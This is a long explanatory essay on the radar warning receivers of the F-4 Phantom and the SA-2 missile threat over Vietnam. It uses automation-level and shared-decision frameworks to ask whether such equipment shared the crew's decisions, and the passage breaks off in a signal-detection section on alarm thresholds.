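# Computer aids in the F-4 Phantom and later combat aircraft, and why they were not seen as sharing the pilot's decisions

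## The F-4 Phantom, its two-person crew and the threats they faced

From the early 1960s, combat aircraft carried more and more electronic equipment that did work crews had done by eye or by rule of thumb, or had not been able to do at all. Some units warned of hostile radars. Others calculated when to fire a missile or drop a bomb, and some also released the bomb. The McDonnell Douglas F-4 Phantom II, a twin-engined, two-seat supersonic fighter-bomber, carried several kinds of this equipment and served long enough to show how they changed. It first flew in 1958 and entered US Navy service at the end of 1960, and production reached 5,195 by 1981. The United States kept it in combat use until 1996, Britain flew it from 1968 to 1992, and a few remain in service.

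The Navy wanted the Phantom for the narrow job of defending a fleet against Soviet bombers, which might attack from high altitude with nuclear weapons. The fighter had to reach the bombers fast, find them at long range and hit them with missiles before its crew could see them. *Sierra Hotel*, a history by a former Phantom pilot (Anderegg, 2001), connects the second seat to this job, with one man flying while the other worked the powerful radar. The US Air Force then adapted the design as a fighter-bomber and took it to Vietnam, where few of the conditions its designers had planned for applied. Its crews there fought small, agile MiG fighters at close quarters and bombed trucks on dirt roads.

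### Who sat in the back

The US Air Force, US Navy and Royal Air Force crewed the Phantom's rear cockpit differently. The US Air Force at first used a second qualified pilot, but from the late 1960s navigators gradually took over the seat as weapon systems officers. The US Navy used a radar intercept officer, and the Royal Air Force used a navigator. David Gledhill's *The Radar Warning Receiver* places the warning equipment's display and controls in the British navigator's cockpit, so the pilot relied on him to read it.

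The back-seater was a full member of the crew, whatever his title. All five American aces of the Vietnam War flew in Phantoms, and the services credited both men aboard with each aircraft shot down. The back-seater also served as a second lookout, but according to Anderegg, neither man could see much behind the line of the wing, and a heavy frame around the windscreen blocked part of the view ahead.

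### Radar and lock-on

A radar antenna sends out short pulses of radio energy in a narrow beam, and a solid object in the beam reflects a little of that energy back. The direction of the antenna gives the object's bearing, and the delay before the echo arrives gives its distance. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if an echo arrives 100 microseconds after the pulse left, the signal has travelled 30 kilometres out and back, and the aircraft is 15 kilometres away. While the radar searches, the antenna sweeps from side to side and each echo leaves a mark on the operator's screen. Engineers call the number of pulses per second the pulse repetition frequency. A higher rate gives more frequent measurements, so the radar can track a moving target more closely.

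When the radar is searching, it shows the operator what is there. To follow one aircraft, he locks on by picking its mark on the screen. The radar then automatically keeps its antenna pointed at that target and continues to measure it.

Lock-on mattered in the Phantom because its Sparrow missile steered by radar energy reflected from the target. The back-seater locked the radar on and the pilot fired. The pilot then had to keep the nose pointed roughly at the target until the missile hit, which could take twenty seconds for a shot from two miles behind a MiG. If the radar lost the target, the missile missed. This risk was small against a bomber flying straight at 40,000 feet but large against a fighter turning hard near the ground, because reflections from the earth swamped the target's echo and the radar could find virtually nothing below the Phantom's own altitude. Anderegg reports that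 fewer than one in ten Sparrows fired over North Vietnam destroyed its target, and he blames the aircraft and the crews' training as well as the missile.

### The SA-2

Phantom crews faced the SA-2, a Soviet-designed surface-to-air missile system that reached North Vietnam in 1965. Nearly all of its tracking and computing took place on the ground. Nalty describes this process in detail in *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official Air Force history.

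A long-range acquisition radar detected aircraft up to 100 nautical miles away. At about a third of that distance, the missile site's crew used a more precise radar, which Western forces called Fan Song. It had two trough-shaped antennas, one scanning sideways and the other up and down, and it could track a chosen aircraft while scanning for others. Acquiring a target, locking on and launching took about 75 seconds. The operators doubled the pulse repetition frequency 30 to 40 seconds before launch to sharpen the picture.

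The missile was 35 feet long and carried a radio beacon so that Fan Song could track it and the aircraft together. A computer calculated where their paths would meet, and a separate transmitter radioed steering commands to the missile, starting within four seconds of launch. At about 23 seconds, when the missile was about 1,000 feet short of the predicted meeting point, a command from the ground armed the warhead. A small radar fuze then set it off near the aircraft. The burst was lethal out to 150 or 200 feet.

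An aircraft could escape the SA-2, which in its 1965 form could not engage anything below 3,000 feet or closer than five nautical miles, and could not follow a hard diving or climbing turn. The doubled pulse rate and the steering commands were both radio signals, so the right equipment could pick them up and give the crew some notice of a launch. Without that equipment, the crew had to see the missile.

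### The loss of 24 July 1965

On the morning of 24 July 1965, four Air Force F-4Cs, call sign Leopard, were cruising at 23,000 feet about 37 nautical miles west of Hanoi to protect a bombing raid from MiGs. All the warning they had came by radio. An RB-66C electronic reconnaissance aircraft detected a Fan Song radar and sent the code phrase "bluebells ringing". Barker (1994), in *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel*, notes that the phrase meant a missile site's radar was transmitting, not that anyone had launched a missile. A second call followed about five minutes later, around the time the sites received the order to fire.

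The Phantoms were still flying straight when the first missile came out of a cloud less than a thousand feet below them, a second or two away. One of the other pilots recalled that it exploded under the formation "before I could press the mike button." It destroyed the aircraft of Captains Richard Keirn and Roscoe Fobair and damaged the other three. Keirn ejected and spent almost eight years as a prisoner of war. Fobair, his back-seater, died. Histories disagree on whether the lost Phantom was Leopard 02 or Leopard 04. Surface-to-air missiles had brought down reconnaissance aircraft before, but by Barker's account this was the first aircraft they had brought down in a major combat operation.

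A warning set in the cockpit might not have saved them, but it would have given them time. By Nalty's figures, the steering signal begins about nineteen seconds before the warhead arms, which is long enough to start a hard turn. The Air Force's Tactical Air Command already had radar warning receivers available for the F-100D, an earlier fighter-bomber, by 1957. But development money was short, fighters had little spare room, and the work never had overriding priority.

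The loss on the approaches to Hanoi changed the Air Force's priorities within weeks. Plunkett (2011) traces the response in *Coming to Grips With SAM Sites*. On 27 July the Air Force sent 46 F-105 fighter-bombers against the two sites it held responsible and lost six of them. The missile units had already moved, leaving anti-aircraft guns and dummy missiles behind. In August the Air Staff in Washington set up a task force on the missile threat. The Navy apparently lost a Phantom to a missile on 24 August, the third American aircraft believed to have been lost that way, according to The Press' *New Missile Report* (1965). The task force's plan of 23 September listed 47 actions, including fitting fighters with radar homing and warning gear. On 19 November the Air Force ordered 500 sets from Applied Technology, based on a $6.7 million draft contract written on a blackboard and photographed with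 a Polaroid. Technicians were installing them in December, starting with F-105s.

### The radar and the warning receiver

On the F-4, "early radar warning" refers to the radar warning receiver, a separate device that detected the beams of other people's radars and alerted the crew. Readers may confuse it with a function of the Phantom's own radar, or with the early-warning radars that countries place along their borders to detect approaching aircraft.

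The fire-control radar in the nose transmitted energy to find aircraft that the crew might want to attack, which also revealed the Phantom to anyone with a suitable receiver. The warning receiver transmitted nothing, and David Gledhill notes that the British set was originally called the "passive warning receiver", which is a clearer name. It covered the full circle around the aircraft, whereas the nose radar searched ahead and performed poorly against anything below. Even when it worked well, the fire-control radar was close to useless against a missile climbing from the ground.

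The receiver could also usually detect a radar from farther away than the radar could detect the aircraft. The radar relied on the small part of its pulse that reflected off the aircraft and travelled back, while the receiver only needed the pulse to reach the aircraft.

The receiver could only detect a radar that was transmitting, and the North Vietnamese learned to transmit late. Nalty describes missile crews who took their tracking from other radars and kept Fan Song warmed up without sending power to its antennas. When the Americans came within range, the operators switched on directly at the high pulse rate, so the doubling of the pulse rate that would have warned the Americans never occurred. A crew could therefore be in danger even when the receiver was picking up no radar in its bands.

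### Ten seconds

The division of work is easiest to see in the first moments after a missile launch. *Take It Down*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, gives the standard escape drill, the "SAM break", as practised by Wild Weasel crews, who flew two-seat aircraft that hunted missile sites. Combined with Nalty's timings for the missile, the drill runs roughly as follows.

At time zero the missile leaves its launcher in a cloud of smoke and dust. The crew may see it if they are looking at the right patch of ground, but they probably are not. Their equipment may already have detected the site's radar and given them a rough direction.

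The steering commands begin some time before the fourth second. When the receiver detects them, it turns on a launch light and sounds a buzzer. The equipment gives no further warning. The Fan Song radar's beam can sweep over several aircraft while tracking one, so the light does not show which aircraft the missile is aimed at.

One of the crew calls "take it down", and both men search the ground for the dust cloud. The back-seater can give this his whole attention, but the pilot also has to fly the aircraft. He rolls it over, pushes the throttles forward and dives to gain speed, turning towards the site. In a British Phantom, the back-seater would also have the receiver's display in front of him and could call out the bearing, while both men heard the raw radar signal in their headsets.

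At about six seconds the missile drops its booster and starts to guide. The pilot rolls upright, still diving, and tries to keep the missile ahead and slightly to one side, where both men can watch it. By the tenth second the outcome depends on their eyesight and his timing. The hardest part comes next, when he must pull the aircraft into a steep climb that the missile, flying nearly twice as fast, cannot match. The missile hits if he pulls up a few moments too early or too late.

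The receiver did not specify a manoeuvre or move any control surface. Navy and Air Force pilots had worked out the break themselves by September 1965, before the Air Force ordered its 500 sets. Even so, the warning light determined when the two crewmen stopped what they were doing and dived steeply. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, missile crews exploited this by simulating launches electronically, which turned on the light and forced the Americans to break when no missile was in the air.

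A false signal could make a pilot dive just as a real one could. The services credited both the pilot and the back-seater with a full kill for each victory. A pilot who dived on the back-seater's word would have said that they had handled the attack together, but when he dived because a light came on, he said that he had decided to dive. Nobody said that the equipment shared the decision, even though it shaped what the crew did within seconds and with their lives at stake.

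## What it would take for a machine to share a decision

Whether Phantom crews were right to say that they alone decided depends on what counts as sharing a decision. A usable definition has to be narrower than influencing the choice, which a patch of cloud or a road sign can do, and broader than being answerable to a court martial, which would rule out every machine from the start. Engineers and doctors have each worked out part of such a definition.

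### Four steps in a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each step to a different degree. In the escape from an SA-2, the Phantom's receiver acquired the information and did a little of the analysis, the crew chose the break, and the pilot flew it.

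Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, illustrates the steps with equipment on airliners. Some of it filters information before it reaches the crew. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the sensors may detect the fire at once, but the bell can stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet. Other equipment analyses information, comparing the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain and colouring the ground on a display according to its height. TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, also selects an action. When it predicts a collision, it announces "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots should start climbing within five seconds. They must fly the climb themselves because TCAS has no connection to the controls.

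Inagaki also separates deciding what is happening from deciding what to do about it. A launch light concerns only the first. Someone could fairly say that the receiver, or the engineer who designed its circuits, decided that a missile was in the air, and that the aircrew accepted this without checking. The light was wrong whenever a missile crew faked a launch.

### A ten-level scale

The best-known scale of how much a machine does comes from research on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of dividing work between a human and a computer. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. They never meant the scale as a guide to design. Later writers usually print a shortened version,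 which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request |
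| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Does everything and disregards the human |

The original scale was different at its lowest levels. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a human did everything up to the decision at those levels, and a computer then carried out the decision. Similarly, a weapons mechanism that only carries out the pilot's choice can do a great deal of work without choosing anything.

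Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, points out that the scale mostly concerns who has the authority to make the final decision, and much less how the human and the computer might work together. On this reading, every level gives that authority to one party. The human has it up to level 5, the computer has it from level 7, and at level 6 it depends on whether the human objects in time. No level describes two parties who must agree, so a machine's place on the scale cannot show that it shared a decision.

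A single scale also makes human control shrink whenever automation grows. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, instead puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The landing of an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, which Cummings describes, fits his two axes better than the single scale. With no engine power, the captain alone chose the river over a nearby airport, while the machine did a lot of the flying. On that type of Airbus, the flight-control system trims the aircraft and computes the best gliding speed after a complete engine failure.

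### Controlling and monitoring

The ten levels have no obvious place for an alert, which offers no options and suggests no action. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA study of airliners, argue that if automation means a machine doing a task in place of a human, then warning systems are automation because they monitor, although people usually take "cockpit automation" to mean autopilots and other equipment that controls the flight path. They therefore treat monitoring as a dimension independent of control, which gives alerts a place. When a machine controls the aircraft, the pilot monitors it, whereas a warning system monitors the pilot.

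An aircraft can automate monitoring and control to different degrees, so no single measure describes how automated it is. When a Phantom pilot turned hard to evade a missile, monitoring was automatic but he flew the aircraft manually. The warning receiver monitored the enemy's radars, not his flying.

Two accidents in the NASA study show how differently crews can treat a warning. At Denver, a DC-9 had reached about 150 knots on its take-off run when the control column began to shake, which signals an imminent stall. The airspeed and nose angle were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on earlier take-offs. They still abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway, severely damaging the aircraft and injuring some of the passengers. In the other accident, a ground-proximity warning sounded three times as an airliner came in to land much too fast. The captain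 continued the landing, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above the proper speed and ran off the far end.

One crew obeyed a false warning and the other ignored a correct one. Both had full authority to choose. The equipment had almost total influence on the first crew's decision and none on the second's, although its formal role was the same in both cases.

Wiener and Curry add that if engineers had automated the choice at Denver, "some distant software designer" would have made it. They expected pilots to keep the larger decisions, such as where to divert in bad weather, and gave four reasons: complexity, the cost of software, legal liability and social pressure. The first two concern what a machine can do at a reasonable price, but liability and social pressure would remain even if the machine were excellent.

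### From alerts to delegation

An **alert** signals that a condition holds but does not specify a response. The Phantom's launch light was an alert. Crews had learned in training to respond to it with a dive, but another air force could have taught a different response to the same light.

**Ranking** means selecting and ordering what the crew sees, using criteria stored in the machine. Unlike an alert, which adds to what the crew knows, ranking may also keep information from them. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747, and reported growing agreement that future systems should prioritize alarms. They asked whether the priorities would always be appropriate and whether pilots would notice if they were not. If the machine leaves something off the display without the pilot's knowledge, he cannot reject that decision the way he can reject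 an alert he thinks is false.

A **recommendation** names an action for the human to take, such as a TCAS advisory to climb. A list of threats in order of danger is a ranking, because the crew must still decide whether to turn, dive or attack.

**Consent** is the human approval a machine needs before it carries out an action it has prepared. After a recommendation, the human carries out the action instead. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what McDaniel had called "consent automation" in 1988, in which the machine displays a pending action and waits for the pilot's approval. This is level 5. At level 6, the machine acts unless the pilot vetoes the action, so it will go ahead even if the pilot is too busy or confused to respond, or is unconscious. Under a consent rule, it would not.

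**Delegation** means letting a machine act within set limits, with the human able to withdraw permission. Unlike consent to a single action, it covers a period or a class of actions. Inagaki gives the example of airline pilots who steer and manage the climb themselves at take-off, often hand both jobs to the automation in cruise, and may take either back for the landing. Engineers call these handovers trading control.

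They also speak of "sharing control", which is different from sharing a decision. In Inagaki's definition, a human and a computer share control when they work on a single function at the same time. Power steering shares control of a car in this sense because it helps the driver turn the wheels, but it has no part in choosing where the car goes.

### Contribution, authority and answerability

Much of the confusion about machines and decisions comes from failing to distinguish contribution, authority and answerability. **Contribution** is how much of the result the machine determines. We can estimate it by asking how far the result would have changed if the machine had produced a different output and everything else had stayed the same. **Authority** is the power to settle the matter, and it is easiest to see when the parties disagree. **Answerability** is the duty to account for the result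 afterwards.

Often one party does the work and another is responsible for it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) notes that automation had created more and more jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do." On an ordinary day, such an operator may do almost nothing to run the plant but is still responsible for everything it does.

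A device can also have the authority to act without weighing any options. Wiener and Curry describe the loss of a twin-engined Nord 262 after take-off from Los Angeles. The aircraft had a device that sensed a loss of engine power and automatically turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, partly so that a hurried crew would not shut down the wrong engine. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device turned the right propeller's blades edge-on although the right engine was working normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the sea with loss of life. The device could act on the propeller without anyone's consent, but it had not compared courses of action and could not give reasons for what it did, so its authority did not make it a partner in the crew's decision.

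### A definition from medicine

In 1982 a US President's Commission on medical ethics published *Making Health Care Decisions*, which helped establish the phrase "shared decision-making". The commission argued that valid consent to treatment comes from a process in which doctor and patient both take part, not just from reciting a form to the patient. Using a cockpit switch to permit a bomb to fall is more like reciting the form than taking part in such a process.

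In *Shared Decision-Making in the Medical Encounter* (1997), Charles, Gafni and Whelan set four conditions for a shared decision. At least two people, the doctor and the patient, must take part. Each must give the other information, both must take steps to build agreement about which treatment they prefer, and they must agree on the one to carry out. Charles, Gafni and Whelan distinguished this from a doctor deciding on the patient's behalf, and from a doctor supplying the facts and leaving the patient to choose alone. A doctor who only supplies facts is in much the same position as a cockpit instrument, because the doctor has no part in the choice even if the patient depends completely on those facts.

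A **shared decision**, adapted for machines, is one in which two parties both weigh the options and have a say in the choice. To weigh options, a party must compare at least two courses of action for the case at hand. To have a say, it must be able to affect the choice by disagreeing, for instance because the other party has to address the objection before going ahead. Giving advice that the other party can ignore without consequence does not count as having a say.

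A **coequal decision-maker** has more than a share in the decision, because its say counts as much as the other party's and neither can settle the matter alone. An airline captain and a co-pilot can share a decision to divert even though the captain has the last word, as long as the captain has to take the co-pilot's objection seriously. So if a human has the last word, the machine is not coequal, but it may still have a share. This definition of sharing is looser than the medical one, which requires agreement at the end. It also doesn't require each party to be answerable for the decision, because that would exclude every machine by definition.

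Applying this test to the cockpits of the 1960s and 1970s is an anachronism. The phrase became established in medicine after Phantom production had ended, and nobody designed a warning receiver with the test's conditions in mind. The test is still useful because it applies the same conditions to a receiver, a bombing computer and a human back-seater.

The idea of people and machines sharing decisions was, however, already in print when the Phantom entered service. Months earlier, in March 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. One of his aims was "to enable men and computers to cooperate in making decisions". He presented this as an expected development, but acknowledged that a programmer had to foresee every alternative and that the whole process stopped when an unforeseen one arose.

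A shared decision is also not necessarily a better one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a simulated control task in which performance was worse when people and a computer generated the options jointly than when either generated them alone. This was one laboratory task, but it is a reason to use "shared" only as a description.

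### Three cases

A smoke alarm wakes a family at three in the morning, and they leave the house. They would have stayed in bed without the alarm, but the decision to leave was theirs. The alarm only detects that something in the air has passed a threshold, and it would make the same noise for burnt toast. It does not compare leaving with staying, and if the father looks into the kitchen and goes back to bed, it has no way to discuss that choice with him. The engineer who set the threshold also had some influence, years earlier and without knowing the house.

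A satellite navigator is a harder case because, in a narrow sense, it does weigh options for the trip at hand. It compares many routes, usually ranks them by journey time, and tells the driver where to turn. In an unfamiliar city it may determine every street the car takes, while the driver chooses only the destination. But if the driver turns right when it has announced a left, it works out a new route from there, and its earlier recommendation has no further effect. The driver may have good reason to turn off. Cummings notes that an automated route planner generally finds the quickest path but may have no information about an accident or bad weather. So although the navigator contributes a lot to the choice of route, it does not share the decision.

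If the crew member in the Phantom's back seat looks over his shoulder, sees a missile and shouts "break left", the pilot turns hard left before seeing it himself. The pilot obeys the shout as fast as he would obey the launch light, and he has no more chance to check it.

The pilot obeyed both the warning light and the back-seater instantly, so his obedience can't show that one shared his decisions and the other didn't. They differed in what they did before he moved. The receiver registered a signal and closed a circuit to turn on the light. The back-seater saw the missile, judged where it was going and chose left over right, and he might have said nothing if it had been heading for another aircraft.

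It is still not obvious who decided to turn. One can say that the back-seater decided and the pilot carried it out, or that the pilot decided, because his hand was on the stick and he could have refused. Or the two of them may have settled it on the ground, when they agreed that either man could call a break and the other would act on it without discussion. By the definition above, the turn was not a shared decision, because the pilot had no time to weigh anything. It was closer to delegation, under a rule that both men had accepted and the pilot could withdraw. They shared the earlier decision to adopt that rule, since both could weigh its merits and either could object.

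So the speed of a pilot's response shows how much he trusted a voice or a light and how little time he had, but not who decided. To determine that, one has to know what the person or machine advising him compared before giving the advice, what would have happened if the two had disagreed, and what they had agreed beforehand. This is hard to judge for TCAS. Inagaki places its advice at level 4, as a mere suggestion, because pilots may disregard it when they are definitely sure that it is wrong. But a pilot with five seconds to respond will seldom be able to be sure.

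The table turns these distinctions into criteria that apply to a person or a machine.

| Criterion | Question to ask | What sharing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | How different would the result have been with a different output? | Some effect; a large one is not enough |
| Weighing | Did it compare at least two courses of action in the case at hand? | Yes, and so did the other party |
| A say | Could its disagreement affect the choice, at the time or under a rule both had accepted? | Yes, for both parties |
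| Authority | Whose word settled a disagreement? | Either party's; for coequal standing, neither could settle it alone |
| Answerability | Who had to account for the result? | Nothing; a separate question |

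## Alerts: the analogue radar warning receiver

In November 1965 the US Air Force ordered 500 AN/APR-25 receivers, which detected radars and showed the crew roughly where those radars were. A companion receiver, the AN/APR-26, warned of a launch by picking up the radio commands that steered an SA-2 missile. Both were analogue devices whose circuits responded directly to the strength and timing of incoming signals, without the computer and stored table of radars that later sets used.

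Applied Technology, the Californian company that made the radar warning receivers, had previously considered ten systems a large production run. In 1966 and 1967 it was shipping 250 sets a month, according to *The Radar Warning Story*, the manufacturer's own history. Its engineers knew very little about the threat, so they designed the equipment to gather as much signal information as possible, and the crew did most of the work of sorting it.

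### From four antennas to a line on a screen

The APR-25 had two antennas on the nose and two on the tail, each pointing 45 degrees off the aircraft's centreline and covering about a quarter of the circle around it. According to Grinnelli Designs' *AN/APR-25 Radar Homing and Warning Receiver*, a flight-simulator manual rather than an official one, each antenna fed three channels, one for each band of radio frequencies in which the designers expected hostile radars.

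The channels used crystal-video detection. A crystal diode, a component that passes current in only one direction, turned each burst of radio energy into a pulse of current. Stronger bursts produced higher pulses. This method covers a whole band at once, so nobody has to tune the receiver to a particular radar, but it discards the exact frequency, which would have helped to tell one radar in the band from another.

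To find the direction of a radar, the set compared the strength of its signal at the four antennas. Suppose the antennas point at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, measured clockwise from the nose, and pick up signals of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0.4. The circuits treat each signal as an arrow pointing the same way as its antenna, and add the four arrows together. Because every antenna sits at 45 degrees to the centreline, each arrow contributes 0.707 of its length (the cosine of 45 degrees) along the aircraft and the same amount across it:

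Forward: 0.707 × (0.8 − 0.2 − 0 + 0.4) = 0.707

Right: 0.707 × (0.8 + 0.2 − 0 − 0.4) = 0.424

The combined arrow points about 31 degrees to the right of the nose, or roughly one o'clock, and is about 0.82 long. A small round screen in the cockpit showed the arrow as a bright line, called a strobe, running outwards from the centre. The top of the screen represented the aircraft's nose.

The receiver showed direction accurately enough to tell the crew where to look. David Gledhill puts the accuracy of the later British set at about five degrees, which at ten nautical miles is an error of almost a mile. Because the antennas were fixed to the aircraft, banking also shifted the strobe, so the bearing became less reliable when the pilot rolled to escape.

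The length of the strobe showed only the strength of the signal. A radar with four times the power at twice the distance would produce a strobe of the same length, so a crew that took a long strobe to mean a radar was close could be wrong.

### Lamps and tones

The style of the line also showed the radar's band. On the American set, as Grinnelli Designs describes it, a solid line meant the band used by the early Fan Song, the SA-2's guidance radar. A dotted line meant the band of a later Fan Song, and a dashed line meant the band that most fighter radars used. On the British set, a solid line instead meant the band that included most fighter radars, and a dashed line meant a lower band that included surveillance radars.

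A panel of lamps identified the radar more specifically. The circuits for each band measured the radar's pulse repetition frequency and the rhythm of its beam sweeping past the aircraft. If both matched the pattern built into the circuit, a lamp lit up to indicate a missile radar, an anti-aircraft gun radar or a fighter. Other radars with a similar pulse rate, or many signals arriving together, could light the same lamp.

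The set also turned the pulses directly into sound. A radar sending 1,000 pulses a second produced a 1,000-hertz tone in the headset. When Fan Song's operators doubled their pulse rate before a launch, the tone rose by an octave. The radar's beam swept from side to side about 16 times a second, which broke the tone into a rattle that crews compared to a rattlesnake's. Crew members who knew the sound could recognise it without looking down at the screen.

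The APR-25 had no memory, so a strobe disappeared when its signal stopped. If the back-seater was looking outside at that moment, he had to remember what he had heard or ask the pilot.

### The launch warning

The APR-26 worked in a lower frequency band, where the missile site transmitted its steering commands. It had an activity light, a launch light and a tone, but it did not show which direction the signal came from.

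When the missile site used all its equipment, the two receivers complemented each other. The US Air Force's *F-4C Wild Weasel Aircraft and Tactics Report* describes what crews called the classic launch sequence. The report was compiled by a squadron that had flown missile-hunting Phantoms over North Vietnam in the winter of 1972–73. In this sequence, the APR-25 showed a strobe, rattled in the headset and lit its missile lamp, and the APR-26 added its two lights and its tone. Together they indicated a missile radar at one o'clock and that someone was steering a missile.

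The squadron saw this sequence on the first night of the December 1972 raids on Hanoi and Haiphong, but seldom at other times. When Wild Weasels were nearby, the missile crews, who already tended to transmit late, kept Fan Song off until the last 10 to 15 seconds of the missile's flight, if they used it at all. This made the missiles less accurate, but it also removed the strobe, the rattle and the missile lamp. The Americans then had only the APR-26's lights and tone to warn them of a launch, with no indication of its direction. The squadron listed this lack of direction among its biggest equipment deficiencies.

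The launch light could also come on later than in 1965. According to the same report, the missile crews usually waited for the booster to drop away before sending steering commands, so a Wild Weasel crew might see the launch before any receiver reacted.

### What the crew had to work out

Even with every lamp lit, the crew did not know whether the missile was coming for them. A former Phantom crewman recalls a small red light that came on when both the horizontal and vertical scanning beams of the Fan Song radar were striking the aircraft. The radar could track only what lay where its beams crossed, so the light narrowed the possible targets, but it did not show which aircraft was the target.

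Aircrews also had to judge whether a missile had really been fired, since missile crews sometimes faked launches. They could check only by eye, which was unreliable at night. The 1972–73 squadron considered it one of its duties to tell real launches from the flares, afterburners and American anti-radar missiles that less experienced crews reported as enemy missiles.

Choosing which way to turn required a bearing, a look outside and some idea of where the other aircraft were. *The Radar Warning Story* describes the back-seater quickly interpreting the display and telling the pilot "which way to duck". It also mentions a "confusing jumble of strobes" that a tense pilot had no time to study. The company behind this history was promoting the newer sets that replaced this one, but the Air Force's own tests support its account. Nalty reports that in late 1965 the Air Force tried similar equipment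 in the single-seat F-105D and found that flying, working the electronics and searching for missile sites were too much for one man.

Nalty's account of an attack on 22 December 1965 shows how the work was divided between the equipment and the crew. Captain John Donovan, in the back of a two-seat F-100F fitted with an early warning set, picked up a distant Fan Song. His pilot, Captain Allen Lamb, approached through a series of mountain valleys, climbing over each ridge until Donovan called a bearing and then rolling down into the next valley. The equipment brought them to the right area, but Lamb had to find the site by eye. He saw a radar van in the middle of what he had taken for a village.

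A correct and complete warning could still fail to save an aircraft. In February 1966, near Vinh, the crew of an EB-66C electronic warfare aircraft detected a Fan Song radar, then the rise in its pulse rate, then the steering commands to the missile. They jammed the radar and turned, but the aircraft was big and slow, and the missile still crippled it. Five of the six men aboard survived.

### Flying with the set switched off

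The crewman who remembers the red light also recalls that some men in his squadron kept their warning gear off when they flew into the most heavily defended part of North Vietnam, around Hanoi and Haiphong. They said the gear gave them too much information and distracted them from the radio and from what was happening around them. This is one man's recollection of what others told him, and it does not show how common the practice was.

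Other crews heard very little. *A Ridge Too Far*, a Phantom pilot's recollection of a raid, describes an eerily quiet run towards the target, with only occasional short beeps from enemy radars.

In other aircraft the equipment often did not work. The US Navy fitted some of its F-4Bs with a different set, the AN/APR-24, in 1966. The website Phantom Phacts quotes squadron documents that list careless wiring, missing spare parts and poor training as causes of the failures. One electronics shop reported estimates that the sets were not working as much as 90% of the time. The Navy removed them when the squadrons came home.

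Even a working receiver could interfere with the crew's other defences. From 1967 Phantoms carried jamming pods, which hid them from Fan Song by transmitting radio noise. On the F-105D, the same noise prevented the pilot from using his warning receiver. Nalty describes how technicians rewired the controls so that the pilot could interrupt the jamming for a few seconds to let the receiver react, though this reduced his protection.

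Crews could turn the set off as an extreme measure. They could also lower the volume, blank out a band or suppress gun-radar warnings, and the British navigator could select the bands one at a time. These controls removed any genuine threat in the same band along with the clutter.

Psychologists would not be surprised that some men turned the receiver off. McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, notes that people tend to disregard imperfect automated aids, even when the advice could help them. Whether these crews were wrong to do so depends on how often the alerts were right and what the crews lost by listening to them.

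### How often an alert is right

A good detector can produce mostly false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Many hours of flying are divided into 10,000 short intervals, of which 100, or 1%, contain a real threat. The receiver detects 95% of real threats and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other intervals.

The receiver therefore sounds for 95 of the 100 real threats and in 495 of the 9,900 harmless intervals. Of these 590 alerts, about 16% are real, so a crew can hear five false alarms in a row even when the receiver is working properly.

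Now suppose that the back-seater checks each alert. He recognises 90% of the real threats and mistakes 10% of the false alarms for real threats, and his errors are independent of the receiver's. On average, he confirms 85.5 of the 95 real alerts and 49.5 of the 495 false ones. About 63% of the alerts he confirms are real.

When checking the alerts, the back-seater dismisses nine or ten real threats that the receiver had caught. Checking also takes time, and the crew had only seconds after a launch.

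The improvement depends heavily on his errors being independent of the receiver's. If he checks the launch light by glancing at a strobe produced by the same misleading signal, he may accept half of the false alarms instead of a tenth. Only about 26% of the alerts he confirms would then be real. Looking out of the window for a dust cloud is a much better check than looking at the instrument panel again.

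How likely an alert is to be right also depends on where the aircraft is. If a real threat is present in 10% of intervals, about 68% of the same receiver's unchecked alerts are right. An alert near Hanoi was more likely to be right than one on the way there, although the lamp looked the same.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers can make a receiver less prone to false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it sounds, but it will then miss more threats. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off mathematically. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* explains that one of the theory's early applications to human perception was to Second World War radar operators, who had to pick out aircraft among meaningless blips. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that the theory applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

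O'Brien and Feldman illustrate the trade-off between misses and false alarms in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* with someone who is listening to a stereo and wonders if the telephone has rung. If he expects an important call, he will get up for a fainter sound, and will sometimes pick up the phone when it hasn't rung. The best threshold depends on how likely a call is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

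For an alarm, the calculation takes only a few steps. Let p be the chance of a threat before the signal arrives. The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more probable the received signal would be with a threat present than without one. After the signal, the odds of a real threat are L × p/(1 − p). Sounding the alarm is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to sound the alarm when

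L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

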